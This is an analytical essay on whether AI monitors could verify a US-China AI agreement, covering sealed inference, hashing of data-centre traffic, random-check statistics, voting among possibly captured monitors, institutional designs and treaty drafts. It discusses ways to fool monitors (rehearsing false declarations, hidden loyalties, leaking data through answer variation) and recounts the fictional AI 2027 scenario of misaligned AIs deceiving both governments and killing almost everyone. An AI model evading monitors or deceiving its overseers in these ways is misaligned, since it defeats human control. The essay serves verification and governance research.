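Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025), in *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference*, ask whether an AI model could act as a trusted third party. Their first example is two millionaires who want to know which of them is richer without revealing how much they have. A mutual friend could hear both figures and announce the answer. In a Trusted Capable Model Environment, an AI model inside a sealed computer takes the friend's place. Cryptography can already solve the millionaires' problem, but it cannot yet handle a mix of contracts, logs and computer code.

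Washington and Beijing might use such a system to check whether a data centre has carried out a forbidden training run. They would first agree on a model, so that neither could substitute its own, and then on a prompt, such as an instruction to answer YES only if the records show a run above the limit. They would also fix the inputs, perhaps a month of logs in a standard format, and limit the outputs to YES or NO, with a filter to block anything else.

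The model must also have no memory, so that it cannot learn from one case or carry information into the next. The operators could enforce this by wiping the machine after every answer. Finally, the parties would fix in advance where information can flow, and both would need a way to confirm that the machine is running the agreed model and prompt. Shumailov and colleagues imagine a chip with the model built into it, which the parties would X-ray, compare with the blueprints and place in an enclosure that blocks radio signals.

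They describe a similar system for a regulator that wants to know whether a business stores customers' data safely. The model reads the company's code and database, but the regulator sees only the answer. For states, this would avoid the problem that a human inspector cannot forget what he has seen. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information, so a thousand answers could reveal no more than about 125 characters of ordinary text. The questions would still need limits, because twenty well-chosen ones can pick out one possibility from a million, which could be enough to locate a secret site.

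The lack of memory also helps impartiality somewhat, because an earlier dispute with a state could not affect the model's judgment of that state unless the dispute was in the file. But it would not reduce any bias already in the model's weights.

Shumailov and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees depend on the model being capable and trustworthy, whereas cryptographic guarantees rest on mathematical proofs. They also point out that ordinary language is too imprecise for anyone to prove that every answer will be correct. For example, if a developer splits one training run into two, governments could disagree about whether it still counts as "a training run above the limit."

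To test capability, they asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash whether 1,000 random networks had been coloured correctly, with no two connected points sharing a colour. It was right 35% of the time and recognised 14% of the correct colourings. Newer models are much more capable, and an ordinary program would suit this job better, but the result still shows why a monitor should be tested on the exact task it will do.

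The hardware is not ready either. Today the system would have to run in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that can certify which program it is running. Shumailov and colleagues note that current AI chips cannot guarantee that their memory stays confidential or that they retain no data afterwards, so operators would have to isolate them and switch them off between uses. Information might also leak through the chip's power use or response time.

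Proving which model is running is easiest if its weights are public, but an attacker with a copy can then practise in private until a false declaration gets past the monitor. The governments could reduce this risk by examining the weights together in a guarded room and taking no copies home, though their experts would then have less time and fewer tools for finding a hidden loyalty.

For rivals, the most serious objection is that relying on a certificate from the chip means trusting whoever made the chip. Beijing may not accept a certificate from an American processor as proof that the processor is behaving properly.

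### Separate computers and a glass boundary

Cankaya's own proposal avoids this objection by letting each government use computers that it trusts. The two sides would exchange information through optical splitters, simple devices that divide the light in a fibre so that two parties receive the same signal. The simplest kind consists of glass fibres fused together, and inspectors can check it under a microscope. For a more thorough examination, they can remove a splitter at short notice and take it to a laboratory.

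If the United States were checking a data centre in China, the system would work like this:

1. Equipment on the data centre's outside connections passes a copy of the traffic to an American device. The device calculates a hash of each small group of data and sends only the hashes to the American inspectors.
2. A splitter gives the Chinese operator a copy of everything the device sends. The operator calculates the same hashes and can confirm that no secrets are leaving with them.
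3. The operator keeps the original data, with a list of what each part contains.
4. The Americans later choose some of the hashes at random and request the data behind them over a one-way link.
5. The operator feeds that data into a sealed room inside the data centre. The room contains at least three groups of computers, one trusted by China, one by the United States and one by a third party. Each group checks the data against the hash, repeats the original computation and looks for violations.
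6. If the three groups agree, both governments receive a short result. If they disagree, nothing leaves the room and an investigation begins.

The Americans already hold the hashes when they make their choice, so the operator cannot replace an embarrassing record with an innocent one. The operator fails the check if it cannot produce data that matches a hash.

Each side might still try to deceive the other. The American device could encode secrets in the timing of its light pulses, for example. To prevent this, Chinese equipment would receive the pulses and resend them on its own schedule. Another splitter would then let the Americans confirm that the hashes had not changed on the way.

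Repeating the computation takes powerful chips, which neither side can fully inspect. Cankaya proposes having a small, simple device send these chips the inputs but not the operator's claimed result, so that a rigged chip could not copy it.

Different chips can also round numbers differently, which might make an honest computation look false. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) reports that software can imitate the original chip's rounding and reproduce a model's output exactly. China could therefore check work done on American chips without using those chips. The demonstration covered several kinds of Nvidia processor, so Huawei processors would need a separate demonstration.

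### What 300 clean checks can prove

Checking everything would be impractical. Baker and colleagues estimate that tapping the fastest connections inside a data centre could fill a one-terabyte hard drive in ten seconds or less. Random checks take far fewer resources, and rivals can calculate how much they prove.

Suppose inspectors check 300 randomly chosen records and always recognise a violation when they see one. If a share *p* of the records contains violations, the probability that all 300 are clean is (1 − *p*)<sup>300</sup>, which equals 5% when *p* is 0.99%. If more than about 1% of the records contained violations, the inspectors would therefore have a greater than 95% chance of finding at least one. So if all 300 come back clean, they can say with 95% confidence that no more than about 1% of the records contain violations.

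The number of checks does not depend on the size of the data centre, which makes the method attractive for very large ones. But a centre with ten million records a day could hide 100,000 violations within the 1% limit. Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean checks. Even then, a single dangerous request among millions would probably escape detection, so random checks are better at deterring large-scale cheating than at catching a rare event.

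The result also applies only to traffic that the system captures. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026), which presents a design for the tapping equipment, excludes undeclared computers from its scope. A government could pass every check at its declared data centres while training a forbidden model at an undeclared site. Detecting that site would require satellites, chip inventories and intelligence.

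Even the monitored cables may leak data. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that an operator could hide information in the small variations between AI answers. In the worst case, a centre with 200,000 chips could send out about 40 megabits a second this way, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Exact recomputation could prevent most of this leakage, because it would reveal any unexplained variation.

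They have not yet tested the device in practice. Amodo says it is building a pilot with a single rack of chips. Harack, Trager and colleagues judge in *Verification for International AI Governance* that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today but probably could after five years of serious effort. Their version would also need a data centre that all parties have inspected.

A mismatch does not always mean cheating, since a stray cosmic ray can also change a number in a computer's memory. Cankaya warns that an agreement would soon collapse if inspectors treated every fault as deliberate, but that a cheat could exploit them if they accepted every excuse. Even if the equipment works perfectly, investigators might give only one country the benefit of the doubt. The governments would need to agree in advance which faults lead to which further checks, and how many each side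 may have.

The sealed room also cannot prove that the AI inspector is fair. Comparing the three groups' results can expose a computer that has altered a calculation, but Cankaya expects AI inspectors to decide harder questions, such as whether a conversation helped somebody plan a cyberattack. If all three groups run the same AI inspector, a bias in it will produce the same wrong verdict three times, and comparing the results won't reveal the error.

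### Voting among monitors

Using different AI monitors would make one model's bias less likely to determine the verdict. Suppose two monitors each have a 90% detection rate and a 2% false-alarm rate, and their errors are independent, so a mistake by one does not make a mistake by the other more likely.

Suppose two monitors each catch 90% of violations and wrongly flag 2% of permitted workloads, and their errors are independent. If both must flag a workload before anyone makes an accusation, they catch 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, of violations and wrongly flag 0.02 × 0.02, or 0.04%, of permitted workloads. If either flag is enough, a violation escapes only when both monitors miss it, so they catch 1 − 0.1 × 0.1, or 99%, of violations. But they also wrongly flag 1 − 0.98 × 0.98, or about 4%, of permitted workloads. Among 10,000 permitted workloads, requiring agreement would produce about four false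 accusations, while accepting either flag would produce nearly 400.

False alarms can make an honest state fail a long series of random checks. With one monitor and a 2% false-alarm rate, such a state would have only a 0.2% chance of passing 300 checks in a row. If two monitors must agree to raise an alarm, its chance is about 89%. But the pair would miss more violations, so 300 clean checks would put the upper limit on cheating at about 1.2% of the records instead of 1%.

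The better rule also depends on whether a government has captured one of the monitors. A captured monitor could protect its sponsor by never flagging it, or harm the sponsor's rival by always flagging it. The table gives the detection rate followed by the false-alarm rate in each case.

| Rule | All monitors honest | One never flags its sponsor | One always flags the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both of two must agree | 81%, 0.04% | 0%, 0% | 90%, 2% |
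| Either of two is enough | 99%, 4% | 90%, 2% | 100%, 100% |
| Two of three must agree | 97%, 0.1% | 81%, 0.04% | 99%, 4% |

If one of two monitors is captured and both must agree to make an accusation, the captured one can block every accusation against its sponsor. If either monitor can make an accusation alone, the captured one cannot block accusations, but it can accuse the rival of anything. Two-out-of-three voting prevents both problems when the other two monitors are honest, because the captured monitor needs support from an honest one to make an accusation, and the two honest ones can outvote it if it tries to block one.

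However, two-out-of-three voting would not restore impartiality. The sponsor would face a false-alarm rate of 0.04% and its rival one of about 4%, so the rival's honest laboratories would be about a hundred times as likely to be wrongly accused. The sponsor's violations would also be more likely to go undetected. A government that captured two of the three monitors would control the verdict, so much depends on who builds the third.

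Disagreements between the monitors could expose one that blatantly favored its sponsor. Two honest monitors would disagree on 18% of a state's violations. A monitor that never flagged its sponsor would disagree with an honest one on 90% of the sponsor's violations, and an investigator who later established the facts could see that the errors all favored the sponsor. A monitor that behaved normally for years and then ignored one important violation would be much harder to spot, because an honest monitor misses one in ten anyway.

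These calculations all assume that the monitors make mistakes independently, which is hard to achieve with AI. Two copies of the same model would be no better than one. Suppose two monitors share half of their mistakes. If both must agree, the false-alarm rate is then 1% instead of 0.04%. If either flag is enough, detection falls from 99% to 95%.

An American monitor and a Chinese monitor might be less independent than their origins suggest. Developers in both countries train models on much of the same internet text, and the Chinese models that Haslett and colleagues surveyed gave answers closer to American values than to Chinese ones. Goel and colleagues found that AI judges favour models with similar mistakes, and that models' mistakes are becoming more alike as models become more capable. If both monitors were trained mainly on data from American data centres, they could misread Chinese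 equipment in the same way, and their agreement would look like confirmation from both sides.

Cankaya wants the computers in the sealed room to come from different supply chains and share as little code as possible. The AI models would need similar separation, with different training data and perhaps different methods. Designers should also measure how often the monitors fail on the same test cases, for each country separately, rather than assume they fail independently because their developers have different nationalities. A simple program that compares power use with the declared workload might add more to a panel than a third language model would, even if it is less accurate on its own.

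### Sharing the data and leaving the verdict to governments

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 leaves governments to judge for themselves whether an explosion was a nuclear test. The treaty's organisation in Vienna has a network of more than 300 stations and laboratories, which detect vibrations in the ground, sea and air and look for radioactive particles. Member states can receive both the raw data and the organisation's analysis, which might give an explosion's location and size. The treaty has not entered into force, partly because the United States and China have not ratified it, but the network is already operating.

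Widely available data can help a state that is falsely accused. In August 1997 American officials suspected that Russia had tested a nuclear weapon at its Arctic site on Novaya Zemlya. Seismologists outside the government studied the recordings and placed the event under the Kara Sea, away from the test site. That November the CIA accepted that the event had not been a nuclear explosion. Experts in other countries could examine the evidence, so Russia did not have to rely on its own denial.

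Members of an AI agreement could share satellite images, chip inventories, hashes and the short results from sealed rooms in the same way. Each government would analyse them with a monitor it trusted. An American monitor biased against China might still mislead the US government, but its output would not become an official finding against China. Other members could also check the claim.

Members of an AI agreement would have less raw evidence to examine than members of the test-ban treaty do, because seismic waves cross borders on their own and contain no trade secrets, while a data centre's owner wants to hide its most revealing records. They would therefore have to take more of the sealed rooms' results on trust. Countries with few AI experts might also use an American or Chinese monitor to interpret the shared data, and so inherit any bias it had.

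## Who should run the monitor and act on its findings?

Whoever supplies the monitor's model, pays its staff or controls its off switch could influence its findings. Rival governments could inspect each other, create an international inspectorate, place the monitor in a neutral country, or run it through a joint secretariat. They would also have to decide who acts when the monitor reports a violation.

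### Four ways to share control

The table sets out how each arrangement would probably work with an AI monitor.

| | Mutual inspection | International inspectorate | Neutral host state | Joint secretariat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Each rival uses its own | The inspectorate adapts or commissions one | The host chooses one, probably foreign | Both rivals approve one, or each adds its own |
| Computers | Each rival brings its own | The inspectorate owns them | They stand on the host's territory | Each rival supplies a set that it trusts |
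| Staff | Each rival's officials | International civil servants | The host's officials | Equal numbers from each rival |
| Money | Each rival pays for its own inspectors | All member states contribute | The host or the rivals pay | The rivals share the cost |
| Who can switch it off | Either rival, by expelling the other's inspectors | The governing board, though a state can refuse access to its own sites | The host | Either rival alone or only both together, depending on the rules |

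Mutual inspection requires the least agreement, since neither government has to accept the other's AI or experts as impartial. American and Chinese inspectors would each use their own country's monitor in the other country's data centres. But third countries would have little reason to believe an accusation from a monitor that the accuser openly controls.

An inspectorate's findings could carry more weight abroad, but it might struggle to hire people who understand the technology. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, says that inspectors at the IAEA and the OPCW earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The OPCW also loses experienced staff because it limits their service to seven years. An AI inspectorate might therefore have to borrow experts from governments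 or companies, a practice that UNMOVIC's founders gave up after the spying in Iraq.

A neutral host such as Switzerland or Singapore could offer a guarded building and legal protection for the staff. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, recommends third countries as meeting places for American and Chinese researchers, who now have few chances to talk directly. Hosting a monitor would be much harder than hosting meetings. Few neutral countries have a leading AI model or make advanced chips, so the host would probably depend on one of the rivals for both. Trump has also said he will not let American companies build data centres abroad, according to KJZZ. Being based in Switzerland does not guarantee neutrality either, since the Swiss company Crypto AG sold encryption machines while secretly owned by the CIA and West German intelligence.

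A joint secretariat avoids relying on a third country, because the rivals choose the managers and approve the model together. However, if both must agree before the secretariat does anything, an accused state can cause deadlock and protect itself by refusing.

### Inspectors at the factory gate

The United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other's missile plants without a neutral party. Under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, thirty American inspectors lived beside a missile factory in Votkinsk, Russia, for thirteen years. According to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, the inspectors watched every truck that left the gate to confirm that none carried the banned SS-20 missile. Soviet inspectors did the same at a Hercules company plant in Utah.

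The United States and the Soviet Union each had inspectors living in the other's country, so each could expect its own inspectors to suffer if it mistreated the other's. Each government relied on reports from its own citizens, so neither had to persuade the other that its inspectors were impartial. The inspectors also had a narrow question to answer, and they could answer it at the gate without learning everything that happened inside.

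A data centre is harder to monitor from the gate, because the same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon, and operators can send the trained model out over a network.

The INF Treaty gave nobody the authority to settle disputes. Complaints went to a commission where the two governments sat as equals, and this worked while both wanted to keep the treaty. Inspections at the two plants ended in 2001. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. Russia denied it, and the United States withdrew in 2019 with the question still unsettled.

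### What 99 inspection mechanisms show

Arms control treaties between two states usually have each state inspect the other. Andersson Sundén and colleagues used a Uppsala University database covering 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015. Bilateral treaties used mutual inspection 95% of the time. Multilateral treaties used institutional inspectors, who work for an international body, 47.4% of the time.

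These percentages are based on mechanisms, and one treaty can contain several. In *Who Watches?*, Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues give a fuller breakdown from the same database, although they count 31 agreements instead of 33. Mutual inspection was used in 58 of the 61 bilateral mechanisms. Of the 38 multilateral mechanisms, 53% used mutual inspection, 26% used a body created by the treaty, and 21% used an existing body. Even in multilateral treaties, states inspected each other slightly more often than they relied on an institution.

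Andersson Sundén and colleagues suggest two reasons why larger treaties use institutions. The first is that so many inspections are difficult to organise. Two states need two sets of inspectors, but 100 states that all inspected each other would need 9,900. The second is that governments find it harder to dismiss a neutral secretariat's findings as political. The counts cannot be used to test the second reason because they do not show whether anybody believed the findings.

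The counts also can't show that having only two parties caused governments to choose mutual inspection. SALT I, the INF Treaty and START were all agreements between Washington and Moscow, so the 95% may partly reflect the habits of one pair of rivals whose negotiators reused earlier texts. The subject of a treaty could matter too, since many countries can make chemical weapons but few have long-range missiles. The database also leaves out failed negotiations, including any in which two rivals signed nothing because they could not agree on an inspectorate.

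Institutional inspectors also used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as inspectors from rival states did. This finding seems relevant to AI, but has the same problem. States might accept permanent sensors more readily from an institution, or the difference might exist just because the IAEA and the test-ban organisation, which both have large sensor networks, deal with materials and explosions that sensors detect well.

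The two teams made different recommendations from the same data, which are compatible with both. Andersson Sundén and colleagues want a new inspectorate for a multilateral AI treaty, modelled on the OPCW, with continuous monitoring of power use, chip exports and cloud computing. Chennery and colleagues would start with bilateral agreements under which governments oversee AI laboratories, and prepare an international inspectorate for later.

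### When would the leading state join?

A government might accept a monitor that only warns it about its rival's progress. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), an article for the defence website War on the Rocks, examines such a scheme for the United States and China. Each country would declare any training run above an agreed size before starting it, and could go ahead if the other side could monitor the run. A jointly governed secretariat would receive limited records of chip use, compare them with chip inventories, and ask for access if something looked wrong. Both governments would agree in advance on what counts as a serious breach and what the consequences would be.

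The trailing country has an obvious reason to want such warnings. Daley argues that the leader would want them too if it expected both countries to keep advancing, doubted that a small lead would turn into a lasting monopoly, and feared the cost of an emergency effort to catch up after a surprise. If the leader thought a lead could be decisive, it would gain more from secrecy and stay out of the monitoring.

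Small differences in these beliefs can change the answer. Suppose the leading government values a lasting monopoly at 100 and sees a 50% chance that, without warnings, a surprise will force it into an emergency effort, which it counts as a loss of 10. Warnings are then worth 5 to it, so it will refuse to join if it thinks secrecy raises its chance of a monopoly by more than five percentage points. An official who believes AI will soon speed up its own development could easily expect a larger increase.

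Daley assumes that there is a deal both sides would accept and does not try to prove it. He also describes how a better monitor could make agreement harder. Software that finds a forbidden training run can also work out a laboratory's schedule from innocent records, so the inspected state restricts what it hands over. Its rival then doubts it more and demands more access, and the inspected state worries more about spying.

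In the 1963 negotiations over a nuclear test ban, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States asked for seven. Neither number came from a technical calculation, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, which were the ones that needed inspecting. Rivals could likewise agree on how accurate an AI monitor is but disagree about whether that is accurate enough.

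### A council of two

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) have drafted an agreement that would ban large training runs. It gives the United States and China joint control as the first, and possibly the only, members of an Executive Council. The Council sets policy, and its members pay the regular budget. A Coalition Technical Body does the technical work and coordinates inspections under a Director-General, whom the Council appoints for four years and can recall. An AI monitor would presumably belong to this technical body, though the draft relies mainly on human inspectors.

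The Council acts only by consensus, and either member can veto a decision by the technical body. Who benefits from the veto depends on what happens when the two members disagree. A training run of more than 10<sup>22</sup> operations cannot begin until both American and Chinese inspectors at the site approve it in writing, so either country can stop the other's run by withholding approval. Once a run has begun, the technical body can order a pause, but the country conducting the run could apparently veto the order.

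Challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to a suspicious site, have the same weakness. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), the Council approves them and works by unanimous consensus. On that wording, either China or the United States could block a challenge inspection on its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote to stop it. A council of two could copy this by letting either member order an inspection, perhaps with a yearly limit to discourage harassment.

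If the Council is deadlocked, the draft leaves each country free to act on its own intelligence. A country with credible evidence that somebody is trying to build superintelligence could impose sanctions or, as a last resort, carry out a limited cyber or military attack. The Council would then review whether the attack was necessary and proportionate. But if the review also needs consensus, the attacker could block a finding against itself.

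Other countries would have little say. An earlier version appeared as *Article III* on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about the dangers of superintelligence. It had all the parties elect the executive council. Under the newer draft, the two founding members may invite other states to join their debates and could later admit them to the Council. Scher and colleagues defend the small council as quicker and closer to the real distribution of power. Taiwan, for example, makes most of the world's AI chips, and the draft suggests that it accept inspections through a separate arrangement, as it does with the IAEA. Beijing could then veto changes to the rules for Taiwanese factories, but Taipei could not.

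Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* finds a similar trade-off. It proposes that several countries build advanced AI together, which it judges more feasible but less legitimate than a project led by the United Nations.

### Who writes the standards?

Somebody has to define which AI systems a monitor treats as dangerous, and China and the United States disagree about who should. Writing from Tsinghua University in Beijing, Dong (2026) argues in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* that American institutions wrote most of the current standards for American companies' products. Dong's example is Mythos, which Anthropic gave to selected institutions in April 2026 and later released more widely. Somebody had to classify it as dangerous and choose who could use it, and Dong thinks these choices followed geopolitical camps more than safety records. If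 Dong is right, safety terms such as "frontier threshold" also protect American firms and make export controls look respectable.

Dong offers no figures on who received access, and a company has a genuine security reason to restrict a model that could help hackers. But standards can favour American firms even if nobody intends it. If engineers develop a safety test on American models, the companies that make those models will understand it best, and Chinese companies will have to pass a test they did not help to design. Dong also concedes that Chinese safety promises do little to reassure Washington without outside checks. The proposed remedy is for rivals to design the tests together and have third parties repeat them.

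Each country also suspects the other's software. Xiao, a colleague of Dong's at Tsinghua, reports that a Chinese government database listed what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and that Alibaba then banned its employees from using Claude. American officials have considered extra security reviews of Chinese models. Either government would therefore find it hard to accept a shared monitor built on the other's model.

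China has created its own organisation. On 16 July 2026, it and 28 other countries signed an agreement to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai. *29 countries sign agreement to establish World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai* (Gokce, 2026) reports that the agreement describes an independent intergovernmental body that will make AI safe, fair and beneficial. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, attended the signing, although WAICO is outside the UN system, as China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) notes. MIRI's council of two would be hard to reconcile with his statement the next day that a handful of countries or companies could not govern AI, which Xinhua reported in *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

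Anadolu Agency's *What to expect from China’s global AI conference* lists WAICO's goals as cooperation on innovation, inclusive development and collaborative governance, so WAICO is not an inspectorate. The founders listed in Supercar Blondie's *World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed with 29 countries* include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa, but not the United States, Japan, India or any EU member. According to Xiao, some people in Washington see WAICO as China's answer to Pax Silica, an American-led group concerned with chip supply. WAICO may give developing countries a say that they lack elsewhere, but Washington would see a monitor based there as Chinese, for the same reasons that Beijing sees an American monitor as American.

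The United States has resisted international control more openly. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that his country rejected centralised control and global governance of AI by international bodies. The administration prefers voluntary measures even at home. An executive order of June 2026 asks developers to give the government up to 30 days of access to certain models before release, but rejects mandatory licensing, according to GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks*. In September Trump was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead, The Straits Times reported. On Daley's reasoning, a leading country that thinks its lead is valuable would act this way, and inspection would also expose more American secrets than Chinese ones if American technology is ahead.

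Trump's position had softened by 20 November, when he announced joint guardrails with Xi. He said "the two of us" would create them, which suggests an agreement between governments and leaves no obvious place for WAICO or the UN. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), the Chinese account of their meeting the day before, says that Xi asked for more communication and coordination on AI safety. Neither statement mentions inspectors or a shared monitor.

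American specialists mostly advise modest steps. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, thinks binding agreements with real force are probably impossible for now. He proposes that each country improve safety for its own reasons while exchanging methods for testing models with the other. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, also want a technical exchange instead of an arms control deal. The Washington think tank IFP would use the same talks to prepare verification measures.

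A joint secretariat would need agencies to work with in both the Chinese and American governments, and these barely exist. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* says that Beijing has no clearly empowered body to evaluate the most advanced AI, while several American agencies are competing for the job. Until that changes, it is unclear who would have authority to approve a shared monitor.

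### Advice, verdicts and automatic restrictions

The mildest way to use a finding is to send it to governments as advice. Each government keeps its right to decide whether to believe the finding and what to do about it, and a mistake by the monitor does little harm if officials catch it. But officials may also ignore a correct finding because they want a trade deal with the accused state.

A binding verdict commits governments to a response. In MIRI's draft, a state has five days to answer an inquiry, and the Council can then require more monitoring, make the state give up chips or call for sanctions. Daley prefers a graduated response that could begin with extra inspections and escalate to loss of market access. An appeal would give the accused state a chance to correct an error before the heavier penalties begin.

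Under automatic restriction, the AI itself slows or stops the suspicious work. The case for this is stronger than the length of the largest training runs suggests, because an agreement may set its limit far below their size, and smaller runs finish sooner. Scher and colleagues estimate that a run of 10<sup>22</sup> operations takes about a week on 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. A data centre with 16,000 of these chips would be a thousand times faster, so it could reach the draft's limit of 10<sup>24</sup> operations in less than a day at full speed, and perhaps two days in practice. The run could be over, and the model copied to another site, before the five days for a reply had passed.

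Mistaken pauses would waste a lot of time, though. Suppose only 31% of the monitor's accusations against a state are right, as in the earlier example of a state that rarely breaks the rules. Of every 100 automatic pauses, 69 would interrupt permitted work. If each pause lasted two days, these 69 projects would lose 138 days in total. If each lasted through a 60-day appeal, they would lose 4,140 days.

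A short pause is therefore much easier to justify than a long one, but somebody has to decide when it ends. If it expires unless both governments renew it, the accused government can let it lapse by refusing. If it continues until both agree to lift it, the accuser can keep its rival's data centre idle without proving anything. The rivals could avoid both problems by giving the decision to a panel with members from third countries.

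Automatic restriction would also be hard to reconcile with what Trump and Xi have said. Xi wants AI to remain under human control, and Bessent told CNBC that the two men had agreed to involve humans in military decisions that use AI, according to Rediff. Shutting down a data centre is not necessarily a military act, but the state that owns it might regard the shutdown as a cyberattack.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a milder use of automation, in which unusual computing activity would trigger an inspection without any government having to make an accusation first. They note that states have not requested challenge inspections when the suspect had a powerful ally. An automatic inspection could still annoy an innocent state, but it would not shut down that state's computers.

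### Should an AI enforce the treaty?

A human inspectorate changes as its staff leave and its members put pressure on it, but an advanced AI might not. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and lock-in*, argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly everything people can, would make it possible to preserve a detailed set of goals perfectly. They say institutions built on AGI could then pursue those goals competently for millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

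Rivals would find some of this durability attractive. A government may refuse to give up an advantage today because it fears that the other side's next leader will break the deal. An AI that reliably enforced the original terms could remove that fear, because no later leader could bribe it, replace it or persuade it to reinterpret them. However, Finnveden and colleagues are describing only what would be technically possible. Perfect enforcement would also preserve the treaty's mistakes. For example, the AI would keep enforcing the original limit on training computation after better algorithms had made it useless.

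*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, warns about an enforcer that both sides helped to create. In one of its endings, the American and Chinese governments ask their most advanced AIs to negotiate peace. The AIs design a joint successor called Consensus-1, and both countries replace their chips with new ones that run only this system. The humans think they have an arms control treaty, but neither AI shares its government's goals, and Consensus-1, which they built to serve their own, later kills almost everyone.

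The story identifies a gap in the case for joint design, although it is fiction and so not evidence that this would happen. Joint design protects each government from the other as long as people on both sides understand what they are approving. If both governments rely on AIs to do the designing and checking, they can both accept the same flaw, and neither would have an independent system left to correct it. The organisation behind the scenario has since proposed its own US-China agreement. *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026) describes how the two countries would track 98.5% of chips and keep them at audited sites, using verification technology that would take one or two years to develop.

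Each state's own AI could also enforce a treaty. The Institute for Law & AI's *Treaty-Following AI* considers agents that comply with a treaty when they act for their government. An American agent might refuse an American official's order to start a training run that the treaty forbids. China would not have to control anything in the United States, but it would need to know that the agents were built this way and that officials used no others. The paper acknowledges that the monitoring this requires would be intrusive.

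### Consent, reasons, appeal and exit

A government is more likely to accept a ruling against it if it agreed to the rules, can see the grounds, can contest them and is free to leave. All four slow the process, though at different stages.

**Requiring consent** delays the monitor's launch and every later change to it. If both governments must approve each new version, neither can introduce a biased update alone. But Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that AI capabilities change on a cycle of 6 to 24 months, so a year of negotiation could leave the monitor out of date. MIRI's draft lets the Director-General change important limits immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it.

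An accused state can't answer a verdict of "violation" without reasons, but it can check specific evidence for mistakes. If it knows the building, the dates and the power readings, it might discover that a meter was broken. An AI can write such an explanation in almost no time. People need longer to remove secrets from it and to check that the evidence supports the verdict, since an AI can produce a plausible justification that played no part in its decision.

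**Appeal** takes the most time after a finding, and it must be decided by someone both sides accept. The Iran-United States Claims Tribunal, set up in 1981 after the hostage crisis, has nine members: three from each country and three from elsewhere. The outside members can break a tie, and the tribunal has decided thousands of claims, but some disputes between the two governments were still open forty years later. An appeal about a training run would have to be decided within days. Governments can also disable an appeals body by leaving its seats empty. The United States blocked new appointments to the World Trade Organization's appeals body until, in December 2019, it had too few members to hear cases. A country that lost a trade dispute could then avoid a binding verdict by appealing to a body that could not rule. An agreement on AI would need a rule for filling vacancies when one rival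 refuses to cooperate.

The right to **exit** matters most to a government that fears the monitor will turn against it. MIRI's draft requires 12 months' notice and lets the other parties use that year to ensure that the departing state does not keep the means to build superintelligence. This protects them from a state that leaves to race ahead. But a state that thought the monitor was biased would have to give up much of its AI industry to leave, so staying would be weak evidence that it trusted the monitor.

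Switching the monitor off is a quicker form of exit. If either government could do this alone, neither would be stuck with a monitor its rival had captured, but a government that planned to cheat could switch it off just before breaking the rules. The agreement could discourage this by requiring both countries to halt large training runs whenever the monitor was off. But the country that was behind could then switch the monitor off at any time to stop both countries' progress, so the country that was ahead might refuse to sign.

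## Would rival states see a fair AI as fair?

Rival states could easily see a fair AI monitor as biased, because each state would compare the monitor's findings with what it already believes. Suppose a monitor examines ten suspicious training runs in China and correctly finds that five broke the rules. Officials in Beijing who think all ten were legal will count five false accusations. Officials in Washington who think all ten were illegal will count five missed violations. Both groups will conclude that the monitor favours the other side.

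Psychologists have studied reactions like these since the 1980s, although mostly in students and ordinary citizens.

### Opposed viewers of the same news

In September 1982 Lebanese militiamen massacred civilians in two Beirut refugee camps that the Israeli army had surrounded. Within weeks, Vallone, Ross and Lepper were recruiting Stanford students to watch 36 minutes of American television news about the killings and Israel's responsibility for them (*The Hostile Media Phenomenon*, 1985). Of the 144 students, 68 were pro-Israeli, 27 were pro-Arab and 49 had neutral or mixed feelings. They usually watched in small groups that included all three kinds of viewer.

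Afterwards they rated the coverage from 1 (strongly biased against Israel) to 9 (strongly biased in its favour), with 5 meaning fair.

| Average answer | Pro-Israeli | Neutral | Pro-Arab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias rating | 2.9 | 3.8 | 6.7 |
| References to Israel that were favourable | 16% | 19% | 42% |
| References to Israel that were unfavourable | 57% | 54% | 26% |
| Neutral viewers who would turn against Israel | 68% | 65% | 37% |

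Both camps thought the news was biased against them, a result now called the hostile media effect. This was partly because they seem to have noticed or remembered different things, since they disagreed even about how many references to Israel were favourable. But when Vallone and colleagues adjusted statistically for what the students thought the programmes contained, the two camps still disagreed about whether such coverage was fair. Someone who is sure that one side is guilty will regard a balanced report as a distortion.

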